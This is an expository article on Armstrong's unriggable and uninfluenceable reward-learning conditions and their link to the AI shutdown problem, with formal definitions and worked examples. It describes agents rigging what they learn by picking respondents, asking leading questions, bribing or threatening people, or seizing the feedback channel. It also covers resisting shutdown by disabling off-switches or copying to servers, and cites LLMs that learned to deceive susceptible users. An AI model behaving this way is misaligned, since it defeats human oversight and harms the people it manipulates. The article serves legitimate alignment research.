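# Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning processes, and whether they define non-interference with a human's shutdown decision

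## Agents that take their goals or orders from a human

Unriggability and uninfluenceability are two mathematical conditions on how an artificial agent learns its goal. They concern agents whose designers leave the goal partly open, so that it depends on what a human says or does while the agent is running. Roughly, the human's verdict on the goal is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the verdict it should expect, and uninfluenceable if the verdict only reflects a fact about the world that the agent does not control. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began working towards these conditions in 2015, and Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) stated them in full in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*.

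The setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent's goal is defined by a reward function, the rule that determines how much reward it gets. Good reward functions are hard to write. A designer usually starts with a simple stand-in for the intended goal, sees the agent find an easy way to get high reward that nobody had in mind, revises the function, and tries again. Partly for this reason, many researchers have turned to agents that learn the reward function from people.

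### Why the human becomes a target

An agent that finishes learning its reward function before it starts acting has little to gain by steering what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues describe the problem that arises when an agent learns and acts at the same time. Its final score then depends on which reward function the human ends up endorsing, and some reward functions are easier to score well on than others. The agent can therefore raise its score by influencing the human's answer.

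Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, lists ways an agent that learns its values by asking questions can influence the answers. It can choose whom to ask, wait until that person is tired, and ask leading or ambiguous questions. It can also choose its hypothetical cases. People react differently to pulling a lever that sends a train into one person and to pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally quite similar, so an agent that generalises from simple examples can collect the ones that lead to the values it prefers. In extreme cases, it can bribe or threaten the respondent, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

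A very small change can make a harmless process harmful. In a 2018 forum post, *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, Armstrong imagines a bot that guards the private part of an internet forum and earns reward for admitting users who know the password. ("Wireheading" means getting reward by tampering with its source instead of doing the task.) If the bot can only send users one fixed message asking for the password, it finds out who knows it. If it can send any message it likes, its best course is to tell everybody the password and let them all in, even though the reward rule is the same. In *Reward function learning: the value function* (2018), Armstrong also compares a list that the agent can only read with one that it can also write on, and he puts "ask the programmer" with the writable list.

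There is some experimental evidence that optimisation finds such openings. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in deployed products, but it shows that manipulation can arise without anyone programming it in.

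### The notation

The agent acts in turns. On each turn it takes an action *a* and receives an observation *o*, so that after *m* turns it has a history

hₘ = a₁o₁a₂o₂ … aₘoₘ

An episode lasts *n* turns, and hₙ is a complete history. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action the agent might take next, given the history so far. An environment, μ, gives the probability of each possible next observation, given the history so far and the action the agent then takes.

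An environment in this sense is a full description of how the world, including the people in it, would respond to anything the agent might do. It includes the fact that a certain person *would* say yes if asked, even if nobody ever asks.

The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts from a prior, ξ, which gives each candidate environment a probability P(μ | ξ), and it updates by Bayes's rule as the history grows:

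P(μ | hₘ, ξ) = P(hₘ | μ) · P(μ | ξ) / P(hₘ | ξ)

Here P(hₘ | μ) is the probability that μ would have produced those observations in response to those actions. An environment becomes more probable if it made the observations likely, and its probability drops to zero if it made them impossible.

A reward function, R, gives a number to every complete history. A learning process, ρ, takes a complete history and returns a probability for each reward function, which Armstrong and colleagues write as

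P(R | hₙ, ρ)

This is the probability that R is the right goal, given the episode's history hₙ. The definition is deliberately very broad, so that the theory can describe bad learning processes as well as good ones. One of Armstrong's examples from 2018 is a household robot whose goal becomes "wash" when it enters one room and "cook" when it enters another. This counts as a learning process, even though the robot chooses the room and learns nothing in the ordinary sense.

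An agent that pursues whatever goal it ends up with will look for the policy with the highest value, where the value is

V(π) = Σ P(hₙ | π, ξ) · [ Σ P(R | hₙ, ρ) · R(hₙ) ]

The outer sum runs over complete histories and the inner one over reward functions. The formula gives the agent a reason to steer the human because the policy affects which histories are likely, and the history affects both the score, R(hₙ), and the weight given to each reward function, P(R | hₙ, ρ). An agent can therefore raise V by doing well at a given goal or by bringing about a history after which the goal is one that is easy to do well at, and the formula does not favour the first method over the second.

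In 2018, Armstrong considered a possible fix in which the agent scores its plans by its current best guess about the goal instead of its final conclusion. He found that this makes the agent inconsistent, in that it would prefer its later self not to follow the same rule. Such an agent also tends to resist learning, because it judges its future actions by values it will no longer hold when it performs them.

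### The banker and the doctor

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks a parent for career advice. The child is undecided between two reward functions, R_B, which rewards becoming a banker, and R_D, which rewards becoming a doctor. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so R_B gives a reward of 10 and R_D gives a reward of 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, these values stay the same whatever else the child does.

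The episode has a single turn. The child can ask the mother (M) or the father (F), and hears "banker" (B) or "doctor" (D). That makes four possible histories, MB, MD, FB and FD. The child treats the first answer as final, whichever parent gives it, so the learning process is

P(R_B | MB, ρ) = P(R_B | FB, ρ) = 1
P(R_D | MD, ρ) = P(R_D | FD, ρ) = 1

with the remaining probabilities zero. There are also four possible environments, one for each pair of answers that the parents would give. Their names put the mother's answer first.

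| Environment | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father |
|---|---|---|
| BB | banker, reward 10 | banker, reward 10 |
| BD | banker, reward 10 | doctor, reward 1 |
| DB | doctor, reward 1 | banker, reward 10 |
| DD | doctor, reward 1 | doctor, reward 1 |

If the child thinks all four possibilities are equally likely, asks the mother, and hears "banker", that answer rules out DB and DD and leaves BB and BD with a probability of one half each. The child now has a career but still has no idea what the father would have said.

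If the child is instead certain from the start of being in BD, asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so a child who maximises V asks the mother. The child has then picked the answer by picking the parent, though from the outside this looks like seeking advice. A child who knows that the parents agree, so that only BB and DD are possible, can't determine the answer by choosing whom to ask. The learning process and the rewards are the same in each case, and only the prior differs.

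### The shutdown problem

An agent may also gain by steering a human's decision about whether to order it to stop. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a person whose finger is on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. Armstrong observes that this precaution gives little protection, because the AI need only take control of the explosives, the detonator, or "the human who will press the button".

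Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned the difficulty into a research problem. Their word for an AI that goes along with its makers' attempts to correct it, even where it has reason to resist, was "corrigible", and they looked for goals that would make an agent shut down on command without giving it a reason to prevent the command or to bring it about. They found none that met all their requirements. The version in most use now comes from Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, who asks for an agent that:

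1. shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button;
2. does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

The last item is there because developers who could make an agent safe only by making it useless might well build a useful, unsafe one instead. Thornley also proves that agents that satisfy some innocent-looking conditions will often violate the middle item.

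The middle item is the hard one to define, because it is unclear where informing the operators ends and interfering with their decision begins. Thornley expects that a powerful agent might resist in several ways, some of them physical, such as disabling the off-switch, copying itself to new servers or blocking access to its power source. Promises and threats leave the off-switch working but influence the person who would use it. Ordinary conversation also influences that person. A useful agent will report to its operators, answer their questions and tell them how it thinks the work is going, and all of this bears on whether they decide to stop it.

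Researchers also disagree about whether the ban should cover both preventing and causing a shutdown request. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, keeps only the rule against preventing one, arguing that it may not be bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

Tests of current models mostly bear on the first item. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a stop request partway through recorded tasks and checked whether the model stopped. Over 63,000 trials with seven models, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of software-repair tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. These rates measure obedience to an order that has already arrived. Because the experimenters supplied the order themselves, a model that could persuade its operator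 never to send one could still score as fully compliant.

The conditions on learning processes seem to give an exact meaning to "does not try to prevent or cause" shutdown, though it is not obvious that an agent that meets them leaves the decision to the human. The verdict would be the human's yes or no on shutdown, and the agent would have to be unable to push it toward either answer. Work on learning processes has been closely tied to work on shutdown from the start. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), for example, treat a human switching an agent off and a human changing its reward function as the same kind of event.

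### From "Cake or Death" to the 2020 paper

The 2015 paper on motivated value selection contains early versions of both conditions. In its main example, an agent is split evenly between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask a human which of the two is right before it acts. Suppose it has already worked out that the human would say "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake, bake one, and score 1. If it does not ask, it will stay evenly split, cause three deaths, and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

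Armstrong took the remedy from probability theory. A Bayesian reasoner cannot expect new evidence to move a belief in a particular direction, because a reasoner who expected that should have changed the belief already. Armstrong asked for the same with values and called it "conservation of expected ethics". Under this rule, no action may change the probability that the agent expects to assign later to a given value being correct. The agent can still learn, since an answer can move its current probability for a value from 0.5 to 0 or to 1, provided that it thought the two outcomes equally likely beforehand.

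Armstrong then found a loophole in the rule. In a modified version of the story, one option is easy (three units) and the other hard (one unit), and the agent will learn which is which before it acts. If it asks about values, a reliable source will tell it that the moral option is the hard one. Cake and death are symmetrical, so asking leaves the expected probability of each at one half, which satisfies the rule. Yet the agent would rather not ask, because hearing the answer cuts its expected score from 1.5 to 1. Armstrong responded by requiring the rule to hold conditional on every fact. He conceded that this might be too strong to be useful, and that it was not clear how to design an agent that obeyed it.

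After a 2016 workshop paper with Jan Leike on interactive reward learning, Armstrong reworked the idea in forum posts. Armstrong (2017), in *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, restated it in terms of rewards instead of general utility functions. *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, also from 2017, introduced the stronger condition by name to address the concern that an agent might set its own goal at random when the human is slow to decide. Armstrong linked rigging to the first Cake or Death story and influence to a later, more elaborate one, and described an uninfluenceable process as one that is unriggable given any background information about the universe.

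The word "riggable" replaced the earlier "biasable", which had too many other meanings. In *Intuitive examples of reward function learning?* (March 2018), Armstrong gives examples from outside AI, including a chief executive who must raise the share price using plans that the board approves, and a researcher who chooses a hypothesis after seeing some of the data. A companion post, *Reward function learning: the learning process*, describes a robot that can take its instructions from an adult or from an infant who answers at random. The adult and infant are recognisably early versions of the mother and father in the 2020 paper. Armstrong wrote that paper with Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg of DeepMind, and it added theorems and small simulations.

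Armstrong was never very hopeful that working systems would meet the conditions. The companion post warns that anything involving human feedback is generally both influenceable and riggable, and suggests that a little rigging might be acceptable in exchange for other good qualities. Armstrong and colleagues likewise conclude that if humans can modify a learning process at run time, it will almost certainly be riggable. Most of the work therefore has to happen before the agent starts, whereas a shutdown button exists so that humans can change their minds afterwards.

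## Two conditions on a learning process

Both conditions start from the rule about belief that Armstrong borrowed in 2015. The beliefs a Bayesian might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is, must average out to the present belief. For a hypothesis H and a possible piece of evidence E,

P(H) = P(H | E) · P(E) + P(H | not E) · P(not E)

Yudkowsky (2007) named the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and Armstrong later adapted the name for ethics. Suppose a researcher gives a theory a probability of 0.8 and expects a test to favour it nine times in ten. If a favourable result would raise the probability to 0.85, an unfavourable one must lower it to 0.35, since 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.8. The likely small gain offsets the unlikely large loss, so the expected probability after the test is still 0.8.

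This only works for propositions that are already settled. In a 2014 post, *Conservation of expected moral evidence, clarified*, Armstrong compares the number of pulsars in the galaxy last year with the number next year. Nothing he does now can shift his average estimate of last year's number. If he were powerful enough, he could shift his estimate of next year's number by building or destroying pulsars, without reasoning incorrectly. Similarly, when a human has yet to decide an agent's goal, the agent could shift its estimate of that goal by influencing the decision.

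The same post describes a child who wants to steal a cookie, suspects that any parent would say stealing it is wrong, and therefore doesn't ask. If the child values leaving the cookie at 0, stealing it without having heard "no" at 1, and stealing it after hearing "no" at −1, then not asking is rational, and the child breaks no law of probability. Armstrong objects to the child's values, because whether stealing is wrong shouldn't depend on whether the child has asked. An agent can therefore be a perfect Bayesian and still manipulate what it learns about its goal, so a designer who wants the goal to be independent of the agent's actions has to require that separately.

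### Unriggability

To state the requirement for reward functions, Armstrong and colleagues take averages of them. An even mixture of R_B and R_D is itself a reward function, which gives each complete history the average of the two scores. A learning process therefore turns each complete history into a single expected reward function,

e(hₙ) = Σ P(R | hₙ, ρ) · R

where the sum runs over reward functions. The process is unriggable for the prior ξ if, from every history hₘ, the quantity

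Σ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) · e(hₙ)

is the same for every policy π. This sum runs over complete histories, and P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) is the probability that the episode ends as hₙ, given what has happened so far, the agent's policy and its prior. In other words, the agent can work out what verdict to expect on average, and it gets the same answer whatever it plans to do. If some policy changes the answer, the process is riggable.

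With only two reward functions, the condition fixes the expected probability of each. With three or more, it is slightly looser, because it fixes the average reward function but not the probability of each one. For example, if one reward function lies exactly midway between two others, an agent can meet the condition and still swap certainty about the middle one for a 50% chance of each of the outer two. This swap does not by itself raise the agent's value, because the value formula also depends only on the average.

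Unriggability has a useful consequence for what happens in the middle of an episode. A learning process only takes complete histories, so halfway through it does not yet give a verdict. One could ask what verdict to expect, but if the process is riggable, the answer depends on what the agent does next. If the process is unriggable, every policy gives the same answer, so it makes sense to speak of *the* expected verdict after a partial history, e(hₘ). Then for any action a,

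Σ P(o | hₘa, ξ) · e(hₘao) = e(hₘ)

where the sum runs over the possible next observations. The reason is that doing a and then carrying on in any way at all is itself a policy, and all policies have the same expected verdict.

Probabilists call a sequence with this property a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game. It goes up and down, but before each bet the gambler expects, on average, to have the same amount afterwards. Likewise, the expected verdict can change a lot during an episode, but the agent can never expect it to rise or fall on average.

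Armstrong's 2018 post *Reward function learning: the learning process* splits unriggability into two parts. The process has to be Bayesian, meaning that its current verdict always equals the expected later one, and it has to be independent of the agent's policy. The household robot that sets its own goal by going into one room or another can have either property, but not both. Suppose its verdict stays at one half until it enters a room. That verdict doesn't depend on the robot's plans, but it isn't Bayesian, because a robot heading for the cooking room is already certain to end up with "cook". If the verdict does take account of where the robot plans to go, it is Bayesian but no longer independent of the robot's policy.

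An example from *Learning and manipulating learning*, the post that introduced the 2020 paper, shows what the condition leaves open. Armstrong imagines that someone has tossed a coin and the agent hasn't seen the result. The right reward function is R_H if the coin shows heads and R_T if it shows tails. The agent may look at the coin or leave it alone. In another version, it may also set the coin to whichever side it likes.

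| Action | Expected probability of R_H | Uncertainty left afterwards (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the coin | 1/2 | 0 |
| Leave it alone | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Set it to heads | 1 | 0 |
| Set it to tails | 0 | 0 |

Before acting, the agent thinks each goal equally likely. If it looks at the coin, it becomes certain of its goal, but the probability it can expect to assign to each goal is still one half on average, the same as if it doesn't look. With only these two actions, the process is therefore unriggable, even though the agent decides whether it learns anything. If the agent can also set the coin, the process is riggable.

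Inspecting an agent's learning rule alone won't reveal whether the agent is finding something out or deciding it. The post opens with a coin lying on a rock. You may visit the coin in an hour, and you have to predict which side will be up an hour after that. The right rule is to go by the side you last saw, and it is still the right rule if you are free to turn the coin over during the visit. In both versions, the rule looks like a prior and an update.

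Some careful-looking procedures are riggable for this reason. The post also puts the "Cake or Death" agent in front of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. Suppose its designers tell it to work out which guard is truthful and, once it is 99% sure, to ask that guard what humans prefer and adopt the answer. If it has reached 98%, expects the guard to say "cake", and would find death much easier to maximise, it does best to stop investigating, since at 99% it would have to commit to cake. It could also use the delay to get control of the truthful guard and force the answer "death". A cruder rule, under which the agent immediately asks a guard at random and believes the reply, doesn't have this problem. The agent may well adopt the wrong answer, but it does learn that either this guard is truthful and humans want what the guard named, or the guard is lying and they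 want the opposite.

### Uninfluenceability

Unriggability only concerns averages. Armstrong also wanted learning about a goal to resemble learning about the outside world, and uninfluenceability is his attempt to define this. In an ordinary learning process, the agent's policy affects the history, and the history determines the reward function. In an uninfluenceable one, the environment determines the reward function, and the history only gives the agent evidence about which environment it is in.

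Armstrong and colleagues write η for a rule that takes an environment and returns a probability for each reward function, P(R | η, μ). The agent can't apply η directly, because it never observes μ. What it has is a history, so it updates its probabilities for the environments and takes an average:

P(R | hₙ, η, ξ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | hₙ, ξ)

The learning process ρ is uninfluenceable for the prior ξ if, for some η, this formula gives the same probabilities as ρ for every reward function and every complete history.

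The agent's actions enter the formula only through P(μ | hₙ, ξ), which depends on the evidence it has collected. The agent can seek more or less evidence, but it can't change which goal goes with which environment. In 2015 Armstrong expected that an agent immune to manipulating its own values would still seek information about them, but only because information leads to better decisions.

The fact that determines the goal can be a fact about a person, such as what the mother would say if the child asked her.

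Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and conservation of expected evidence explains why. Which environment the agent is in is a settled matter, like last year's pulsars. If the agent averages P(μ | hₙ, ξ) over everything it might go on to see, it therefore gets back its current probability, P(μ | hₘ, ξ), under any policy. The expected probability of a reward function R at the end of the episode is then

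Σ P(μ | hₘ, ξ) · P(R | η, μ)

and π has dropped out. The converse is true only in part.

*Uninfluenceable learning agents* gives an example of a learning process that can be unriggable but still influenceable. An agent can wait for a human to say which of two reward functions is correct, or pick one at random. Each function is equally likely under either method. If only the human's answer determines the reward function, the process is uninfluenceable. If the random pick can also determine it, the process is influenceable, because the agent can replace what the human would have said with a random result. It is still unriggable, because the odds are even whatever the agent does.

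### Four priors for the same family

The parent example makes it possible to check both conditions by hand. The mother says "banker" in BB and BD, and the father says it in BB and DB, so the child's chance of hearing "banker" is

P(BB) + P(BD) from the mother
P(BB) + P(DB) from the father

and the difference between the two is P(BD) − P(DB). As Armstrong points out in a 2021 post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, the process is unriggable exactly when P(BD) = P(DB). The parents may disagree as often as they like, as long as the child thinks both kinds of disagreement equally likely. Choosing a parent by tossing a coin makes no difference, because it only gives the child a mixture of the two chances.

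Uninfluenceability requires both P(BD) and P(DB) to be zero. The table below lists the three priors that Armstrong and colleagues use and a fourth with less tidy numbers.

| Prior | P(BB) | P(BD) | P(DB) | P(DD) | "Banker" if the child asks the mother | "Banker" if the child asks the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ξ₁ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
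| ξ₂ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| ξ₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | riggable |
| ξ₄ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | riggable |

Under ξ₁ the parents are sure to agree. The rule η assigns R_B to BB and R_D to DD. The child learns from either parent's answer whether it is in BB or DD, which was already fixed before it asked.

Under ξ₂, where every combination is equally likely, the chances are still even, but there is no suitable η. We can show this by assuming that one exists and working out what it would have to assign to BD.

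1. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", BB and BD are left, with probability one half each, and the learning process is certain of R_B. The average of P(R_B | η, BB) and P(R_B | η, BD) must then be 1. No probability can exceed 1, so both of them equal 1. In particular, η gives R_B probability 1 in BD.
2. If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", BD and DD are left, and the process is certain of R_D. By the same reasoning, η gives R_D probability 1 in BD.

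Two different reward functions can't both have probability 1 in the same environment, so η doesn't exist and the process is influenceable. The same argument applies whenever BD has nonzero probability, even if the four probabilities aren't equal, and a symmetric argument applies to DB. The process can therefore be uninfluenceable only if BD and DB both have probability zero.

If a child's parents would disagree, there is no fact about which career is right for the child, because under this learning process the answer depends on which parent the child asks. Under ξ₂, the parents would disagree half the time, and when the child picks a parent, it has no idea which career that choice will favor.

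Ryan Carey suggested an analogy with medical trials in a comment on Armstrong's (2020) post *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, which compares this approach with a similar one. A treatment that helps half the patients and harms the other half equally has an average effect of zero, though it affects every patient. Carey guessed that unriggability resembles a zero average effect and uninfluenceability a zero effect on each individual. The parents example fits this well. Asking the father instead of the mother changes the right career from banker to doctor in BD and from doctor to banker in DB. Under ξ₂ these effects cancel, while under ξ₁ neither ever occurs. An effect here means a change in which career is right, not in what the child knows about it, just as looking at a coin tells the agent how it landed but doesn't change that.

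Under ξ₃ the child already knows both answers and gets to choose between them. Armstrong and colleagues say that this isn't really learning.

The prior ξ₄ is probably closer to most real cases, because the child is unsure what either parent will say but has some idea which parent is more likely to give which answer. Asking the mother raises the chance of "banker" from 0.5 to 0.7. With a reward of 10 for banking and 1 for medicine, asking her has an expected reward of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3, and asking the father has an expected reward of 5.5. Under ξ₁ and ξ₂, the expected reward is 5.5 for either parent, so the child has no preference.

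The problem is the rule that the first parent to answer decides the right career. If the rule were "the right career is the one the mother would name", the process would be uninfluenceable under all four priors, since her answer is a fact about the environment. A child with the prior ξ₂ who asked the father would then learn nothing about the right career, and its probability would stay at one half.

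That rule does not guarantee a good career, however. "Do the opposite of what the mother would say" is also uninfluenceable, as is a process that ignores both parents and always returns R_B. Armstrong gives a similar warning in *Reward function learning: the learning process*, where taking orders from the infant is just as uninfluenceable as taking them from the adult. In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, the AI safety researcher Koen Holtman adds a worse case, in which the agent's reward function counts how much its human teacher smiles and nothing the agent does can change that function. The learning process meets both conditions, yet the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The conditions protect the choice of goal but do not restrict what the agent does to people in pursuit of it.

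### Dependence on the agent's prior

Both definitions depend on the prior ξ and not on the true environment. Suppose the true environment is BD, in which the parents disagree. The process is riggable for a child with the prior ξ₃, who knows this. It is unriggable for a child with the prior ξ₂, and uninfluenceable for a child with the prior ξ₁, who wrongly believes that the parents always agree. All three children have the same parents and the same rule, and in each case the choice of parent decides the career.

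It makes sense to define the conditions in terms of the agent's beliefs, because the agent acts on those beliefs. If it believes that no policy can shift the expected verdict, it has no reason to try to push the verdict towards an easier goal. But it may still have a large effect on the verdict without expecting to, and someone who knows more than the agent could predict that effect.

Holtman objects to this feature. He would rather start with useful constraints on the actual environment, and put them into the prior only as a fallback when the environment doesn't satisfy them. He worries that if people in the real world plainly can be influenced, an agent whose prior rules this out must be making strange assumptions that could lead it to behave inefficiently or unsafely. He tried to construct a toy example of this but didn't find one that clarified things for him, so his objection remains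 a reasonable suspicion. The child with the prior ξ₁ is a mild case, since its process passes the stricter test only because the child is mistaken about its parents.

It is also hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whether its learning process is riggable. Armstrong and colleagues note that an agent maximising the value V is equivalent to one with a single ordinary reward function, which gives each complete history the average score the learning process would assign it. A designer can't tell from that function whether the process is riggable, and has to examine the learning process itself and the agent's beliefs.

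Those beliefs change as the agent learns, which can easily break an equality like P(BD) = P(DB). In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong considers a robot in the child's position that finds one of its parents' diaries before it asks anything. Suppose the robot starts from ξ₂ and finds the mother's diary, which is equally likely to favour either career. Reading it makes the robot 90% sure of her answer but gives it no information about the father's. If the diary favours banking, the probability of hearing "banker" is now 0.9 if the robot asks the mother and 0.5 if it asks the father.

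The robot can exploit this before it opens the diary. It can plan to read it, then ask the mother if the diary favours banking and the father otherwise. The chance of "banker" under that plan is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, compared with 0.5 if the robot leaves the diary shut. So the process is riggable from the start if the robot can read the diary, even though its prior over the parents' answers is still the even ξ₂.

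## How close the two conditions are

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because no policy can shift the agent's expected belief about which environment it is in. The converse is false, as the child with the prior ξ₂ shows. But Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, their Theorem 4. For any process ρ that is unriggable for a prior ξ, there is another process ρ′, with its own prior ξ′ over its own set of environments, such that:

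- ξ′ gives every possible next observation the same probability as ξ does, after any history and action;
- ρ′ has the same expected reward function as ρ on every complete history;
- ρ′ is uninfluenceable for ξ′.

The value of a policy depends only on how likely each history is and on the expected reward function for that history. Both are the same for ρ and ρ′, so each policy has the same value under either, and the best policies are the same.

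This makes the two conditions easy to confuse. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) takes the word "uninfluenceable" from Armstrong and colleagues but explains it as having the same expected output whatever the agent does, which is the test for unriggability. Whether the difference matters depends on what the new environments are like.

### The ghost

Armstrong illustrates such an environment informally with a ghost that has an opinion about the child's career. Once the child has chosen which parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and answers for them. There are now only two environments, one in which the ghost favours banking and one in which it favours medicine. Either parent's answer reveals which one the child is in, so the process is uninfluenceable.

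For the ghost to stand in for the original parents, its probability of favouring banking has to equal both the mother's probability of saying "banker", P(BB) + P(BD), and the father's, P(BB) + P(DB). This is possible only if P(BD) = P(DB), which is exactly the condition for the original process to be unriggable. Under ξ₂, a ghost equally likely to favour either career works. Under ξ₄, the mother says "banker" with probability 0.7 and the father with probability 0.5, so no ghost with a single opinion can match both.

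A child who asks one parent once can't tell whether there is a ghost, but two children who compared their answers might be able to. Under ξ₂, if the mother tells one child "banker", there is still an even chance that the father tells the other "doctor". If there is a ghost, both children always hear the same answer.

*Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) makes this distinction precise. (A POMDP is an environment that the agent can only partly observe.) Two environments are equivalent if a single agent could never tell them apart, whatever it did. They are counterfactually equivalent if several agents that shared the environment and acted differently couldn't tell them apart either. The parents and the ghost are equivalent but not counterfactually equivalent, and Theorem 4 guarantees only equivalence. Equivalence preserves what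 the agent can expect to see after each action, but not how the result of one action is related to the result that another would have had. This is a serious gap when judging whether an agent interfered with a decision, because interference usually depends on what the human would have decided if the agent had acted differently.

### Two worlds for a yes or no verdict

When the verdict is a plain yes or no, such as whether to shut down, there is a simple way to build a ghost for any unriggable process, however many turns it lasts. Let e(h) be the probability of "yes" that the agent expects after history h. Because the process is unriggable, e(h) doesn't depend on the agent's plans, and it is a martingale:

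Σ P(o | ha, ξ) · e(hao) = e(h)

Now define two environments by adjusting the probability of each observation:

P(o | ha, yes world) = P(o | ha, ξ) · e(hao) / e(h)
P(o | ha, no world) = P(o | ha, ξ) · (1 − e(hao)) / (1 − e(h))

Observations that make "yes" more likely are more common in the yes world, and those that make it less likely are more common in the no world. None of these numbers is negative. By the martingale property, the numbers for the yes world add up to e(h)/e(h) = 1 over the possible observations, and those for the no world add up to (1 − e(h))/(1 − e(h)) = 1. They are therefore valid probabilities. (If e(h) is 0 or 1, one of the formulas divides by zero, but the agent has then already ruled out the world in question, so any probabilities will do there.)

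Suppose an agent puts the chance of a shutdown order at 0.2. It can send its operator a progress report and see how the operator reacts.

| Operator's reaction | Probability | Chance of "yes" afterwards | Probability in the yes world | Probability in the no world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.1 |
| Calm | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.9 / 0.8 = 0.9 |

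The agent can also send nothing, in which case it sees nothing and the chance of an order stays at 0.2 in its estimation.

What remains is to check that the agent's belief in the yes world always equals e(h). Let h₀ be the empty history at the start, and let the agent begin by giving the yes world probability e(h₀). Multiplying the adjusted probabilities along a history, each e(h) cancels with the next, which leaves

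P(hₘ | yes world) = P(hₘ | ξ) · e(hₘ) / e(h₀)
P(hₘ | no world) = P(hₘ | ξ) · (1 − e(hₘ)) / (1 − e(h₀))

If the agent weights these by its starting probabilities for the two worlds and adds them, it gets P(hₘ | ξ), so it expects to see exactly what it expected before. Bayes's rule then gives

P(yes world | hₘ) = e(h₀) · P(hₘ | yes world) / P(hₘ | ξ) = e(hₘ)

In the example, a worried reaction raises the probability of the yes world from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 0.6. If η assigns "yes" to the yes world and "no" to the no world, the process is uninfluenceable for the new prior and gives the original probability of "yes" on every complete history.

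The argument uses standard results. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) proves the single-step version: if a set of possible later beliefs averages out to the present belief, some signal could produce them. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020) gives this result its usual name, the Splitting Lemma. Probabilists call the many-step adjustment Doob's h-transform, and *At the Edge of Criticality* (2016) sets out the general form. Unriggability matters because the agent can choose between actions, and the same two worlds must work for every action. In a riggable process, different actions can lead to different expected verdicts from the same history, and then no single value of e(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1 after every action.

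An unriggable process need not track anything the human already thinks, because the yes world is a mathematical device. Campbell and Engelund (2026) point out in *Embedding martingale diffusions as binary posteriors in sequential inference* that a martingale between 0 and 1 can always be represented as an observer's belief in a hidden fact, but that this alone doesn't identify what the observer is learning from. One construction they mention is to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and call the hidden fact true if the number is no higher than the martingale's final value, so whether the fact is true depends partly on the random draw.

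The same goes for a shutdown order. Suppose an agent can consult either of two operators, and each is equally likely to order a shutdown. The construction supplies one world in which both would order it and another in which neither would. The real operators may disagree, and if they do, the agent's choice of operator determines whether a shutdown is ordered, even though the probability of shutdown is the same whichever one it consults.

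Armstrong discusses a similar confusion in *Learning values, or defining them?*, where he compares asking whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars with asking who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which Maradona scored with his hand. The teapot question has an answer even if nobody ever finds it, but the answer to the football question depends on whether "won" refers to the official result or to the rules of the game. Knowing more about the match wouldn't settle which is meant. Armstrong thinks many methods described as discovering a person's true reward function actually define one. The two-world construction can make a definition look like a discovery because it produces a hidden fact whether or not there was anything to discover.

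### Goals that neither parent named

The proof of Theorem 4 instead builds η′, a rule that assigns a reward function to each environment, by adding up how much each possible answer would change the child's expectations.

Under ξ₂ the child starts with the average ½R_B + ½R_D. Hearing "banker" moves this to R_B, a change of ½R_B − ½R_D. Hearing "doctor" makes the opposite change. For each environment, the construction takes the starting average and adds both the change from the mother's answer and the change from the father's, although the child will hear only one answer.

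| Environment | Reward function under η′ | Its value if R_B gives 10 and R_D gives 1 |
|---|---|---|
| BB | 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D | 14.5 |
| BD | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D | 5.5 |
| DB | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D | 5.5 |
| DD | 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B | −3.5 |

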